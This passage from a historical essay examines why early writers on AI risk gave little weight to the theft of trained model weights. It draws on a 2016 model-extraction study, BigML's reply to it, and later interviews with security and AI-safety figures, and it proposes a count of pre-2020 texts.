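The researchers trained models in their own accounts, rather than attacking real customers, and then tried to copy them using only the queries that the services allowed. All four copies in the table below agreed with the original on every input tested.

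| Service | Type of model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adults' incomes | 1,485 | 2.5 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 10.5 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree | How Americans like their steak | 4,013 | 35 minutes |

The algebra does not work on a decision tree, because a tree sorts inputs through a series of questions. The researchers instead changed one input at a time and watched for changes in the answer and its confidence score, which showed them where the tree branched. The two attacks on Amazon cost 7 and 15 cents.

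Tramèr and colleagues also copied small neural networks on their own computers. One had 2,225 parameters, and after 11,125 queries the copy agreed with it on 99.96% of test inputs. Hiding the confidence scores made copying harder, but with about 108,000 queries per network on average, the copies still agreed with the originals on about 99% of test inputs. The researchers doubted that an attack this large would save money compared with paying for predictions honestly.

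That doubt is much stronger for a large model. The successful attack on the small network used five queries per parameter. At that rate, copying GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, would take 875 billion queries. At Google's minimum 2016 price of 50 cents per thousand queries, the attack would cost about $440 million, over 100 times what GPT-3 cost to train. This comparison is rough, since a language model's answers can carry more information than a classifier's and an attacker might settle for a partial copy. Still, querying was a cheap way to copy a model with a few thousand parameters, while a thief who wants an exact copy of a frontier model with billions does better to break in and take the file.

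The two threats also require different defenses. A service can make extraction harder by rounding its confidence scores or blocking suspicious patterns of queries, but neither measure protects the stored file from an intruder or a dishonest employee. The harms Tramèr and colleagues listed were lost fees, leaks of private training data, and criminals evading spam or fraud filters. These harms are real but far less severe than the catastrophes that writers on AI risk had in mind.

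BigML was not worried even about the lost fees. Its reply, *Hype or Reality?* (atakancetinsoy, 2016), called many of the results obvious, because anyone who can query a model can use its answers to train another, much as someone could work out an airline's pricing by looking up enough fares. None of BigML's customers was charging for predictions, and one who did could set a price that made copying too expensive. BigML compared most of the attacks to defeating copy protection on software, which is illegal but seldom dangerous to the public, and suggested that security researchers who need a paper see everything as a "security issue". BigML had a business to defend, but it was right that the models at risk were of little public importance.

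Security researchers kept working on the problem anyway. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) cites a 2019 method for detecting extraction and a 2020 paper on copying services built on the language model BERT. Another paper it cites, on extracting complex models, has "Real Threat or Boogeyman?" in its title, so people in the field had doubts too.

The idea of stealing a trained model was therefore available before 2020 to anyone who looked for it. People could notice it even when models were cheap to train, since the models in the 2016 study were tiny. Security researchers noticed because they look for anything an owner wants to keep secret, and few of them worked in the small groups studying AI risk. This makes it more plausible that those groups simply overlooked the idea. But a writer on AI risk could also have read the study and reasonably decided that copying small models, such as one of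 steak preferences, had little to do with the risk of human extinction.

### A security expert's answer in 2019

At least one security expert considered the secrecy of trained models before GPT-3 and judged it of limited value. In an October 2019 interview for 80,000 Hours, *Bruce Schneier on how insecure electronic voting could break the United States*, Rob Wiblin asked Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, whether a company like DeepMind could keep its algorithms safe from the Chinese government if they were worth billions of dollars.

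Wiblin had asked about algorithms, but Schneier brought up trained models. He said AI systems were public, while the training data and "the resulting model" tended to be secret. He added that such secrets don't last long and that companies should rely on moving fast, because the best technology would be out of date within six months. He still thought security was worth paying for. Google had hired many specialists after Chinese hackers broke in, and Schneier thought it was probably secure against most attacks by states. Elsewhere in the interview, he listed "model stealing" among problems that already existed, in a passage that 80,000 Hours reprinted in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025).

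This is good evidence of a judgement that hindsight can't have influenced. It also fits the explanation based on cheap models, because a thief who could build something similar in six months would gain little by stealing a secret that loses its value in that time. Two students had published their copy of GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced the original.

But Schneier's reasoning applies mainly to competitors. Nevo, who led the RAND study, told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that he was more worried about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible. A model that can help with that remains dangerous even if its developer has a better one a few months later. Schneier was one expert answering an interviewer's question, so his view may not have been common among people who worked on AI risk.

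### What participants have said since

Nova DasSarma, who was responsible for security at Anthropic, gave one of the earliest accounts in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on March 31, 2022. She described a model's weights as an extremely expensive asset for their size, since a few gigabytes might cost millions of dollars to produce. When asked whether anyone had ever stolen an AI model, she couldn't think of a case, but added that a victim might have kept quiet.

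Wiblin suggested that thieves used to have less reason to steal models because they could often replicate them. DasSarma agreed and added that people saw the data, which was openly available, as the valuable part. Her answer supports the explanation that models were cheap, and she gave it before the LLaMA leak and most of the policy interest in weights. But Wiblin had proposed the main idea himself, so she may have been agreeing with a plausible suggestion rather than remembering what people had thought.

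DasSarma also gave a reason to doubt the explanation based on fast takeoff. If only a small improvement separates a harmless model from one that takes off, a developer should guard the harmless one more closely, because a thief might be able to make that improvement. She thought developers should try as hard as they could to prevent theft whether takeoff was fast or slow.

In AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), Ladish said that a thief can use stolen model weights almost immediately. He contrasted this with the stolen plans for the American F-35 fighter, which were useful to China but did not include the manufacturing skills needed to build one.

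Yet Ladish thought that source code was probably even more important than weights. He was most afraid that a careful developer might stop at a certain level to work on safety, while a thief with the code could go on to build a more powerful system than the stolen one. This is close to what Yudkowsky had feared in 2017. Ladish had been working on AI security for at least two years and still ranked code first, so people could worry about weights without abandoning the older view that code mattered more.

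Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was more emphatic about weights, saying in an interview excerpted by 80,000 Hours that almost every story in which the future goes well includes the condition that nobody evil steals them. He also thought security had not received enough attention. When he asked a security professional to look out for people Open Philanthropy might hire, the professional laughed and said that everyone asked that, and that all the good people already had amazing jobs.

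This agrees with Zabel and Muehlhauser's account of the search for an expert, but they also worked at Open Philanthropy, so it adds detail more than independent confirmation. The difference in wording may be more revealing, since Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote about "AI-related intellectual property" in 2019, whereas Karnofsky named the weights. People at Open Philanthropy had worried about theft all along, but they had become more specific about what they expected thieves to take.

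Brundage's 2017 careers guide asked how AI would affect hacking but not who might steal AI. In 2025, he argued that weights were the best thing to protect, mainly because the files are so large and so few people need direct access to them. He answered the objection that rivals can build similar models cheaply by pointing to rising training costs. That answer would have been weaker in 2017, which gives the explanation based on costs a little support. He added that even if some weights are not worth protecting, it is still worth developing ways to protect the ones that are. He could have made that argument in 2017, and he did not explain why he hadn't.

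Comparing texts from different years is safer than relying on people's memories. Of these four people, only DasSarma was answering a question about why theft had seemed unimportant. Ladish and Karnofsky were also trying to get more people to work on security, which gave them a reason to stress how little others had done. Journalists and podcasters tend to interview people who now think weights matter. Someone who considered the problem in 2015, dismissed it and moved on to other work is unlikely to have left an account.

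### What the records leave out

Few documents from before 2020 discuss the theft of advanced AI at any length, and some of the best evidence comes from single sentences. The claim that the concern was "a common view" rests on one essay. Yudkowsky's list became public more than four years after he wrote it, and other relevant documents may still be private. Nobody recorded most of the conversations in which people in this small field formed their opinions.

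Thefts may be missing from the record too. Ladish told AXRP that he wanted better "security epistemology", meaning ways of knowing whether defenses work. An engineer can measure how often a website goes down, but a security team that sees no intrusions may have good defenses, no attackers, or attackers too skilled to detect. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said that the public had not known about most of the targets on leaked lists from the American National Security Agency. He suspected that states had already stolen important AI secrets. If a company discovered such a theft and kept quiet, its staff could have become concerned for a reason outsiders still don't know.

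The causes also overlap within individuals. If a researcher in 2016 held several of these beliefs, any one would have been enough to make weights seem unimportant. It may therefore make no sense to ask which one did, and even the researcher might not know.

Internal records from OpenAI and DeepMind would help most. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 from February to November 2019, and its access logs from those months could show how many employees could copy the weights. If only a few could, and the company watched for unusual transfers, then it took theft seriously without saying so in public. If anyone on the staff could copy them, then OpenAI neglected the risk in practice as well as in its publications. Security budgets and the dates of the first full-time security hires would show whether protection grew with the cost of training or jumped after a particular event.

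A systematic count of texts would also be worthwhile, and anyone could do it. Researchers could draw a random sample of papers, blog posts and forum discussions about advanced AI from before 2020, and have two people read each one independently. They would record whether the author mentions theft, what a thief would take, and any reason given for not worrying. A keyword search would not be enough, because an author might write "the system" or "the AI" where people now write "weights". If *n* texts contain no mention of stolen weights, the highest rate *p* that is still reasonably consistent with that result satisfies

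(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or roughly *p* = 3/*n*.

If none of 300 texts mentioned protecting model weights, that would suggest that fewer than about 1% of such texts did. Extending the count to 2023 would show whether mentions rose soon after GPT-3 or only as training became much more expensive.

Interviews could fill some of the remaining gaps while people still remember. The interviewer should first ask what an AI project in 2016 needed to keep secret, and mention weights only after the person has answered.
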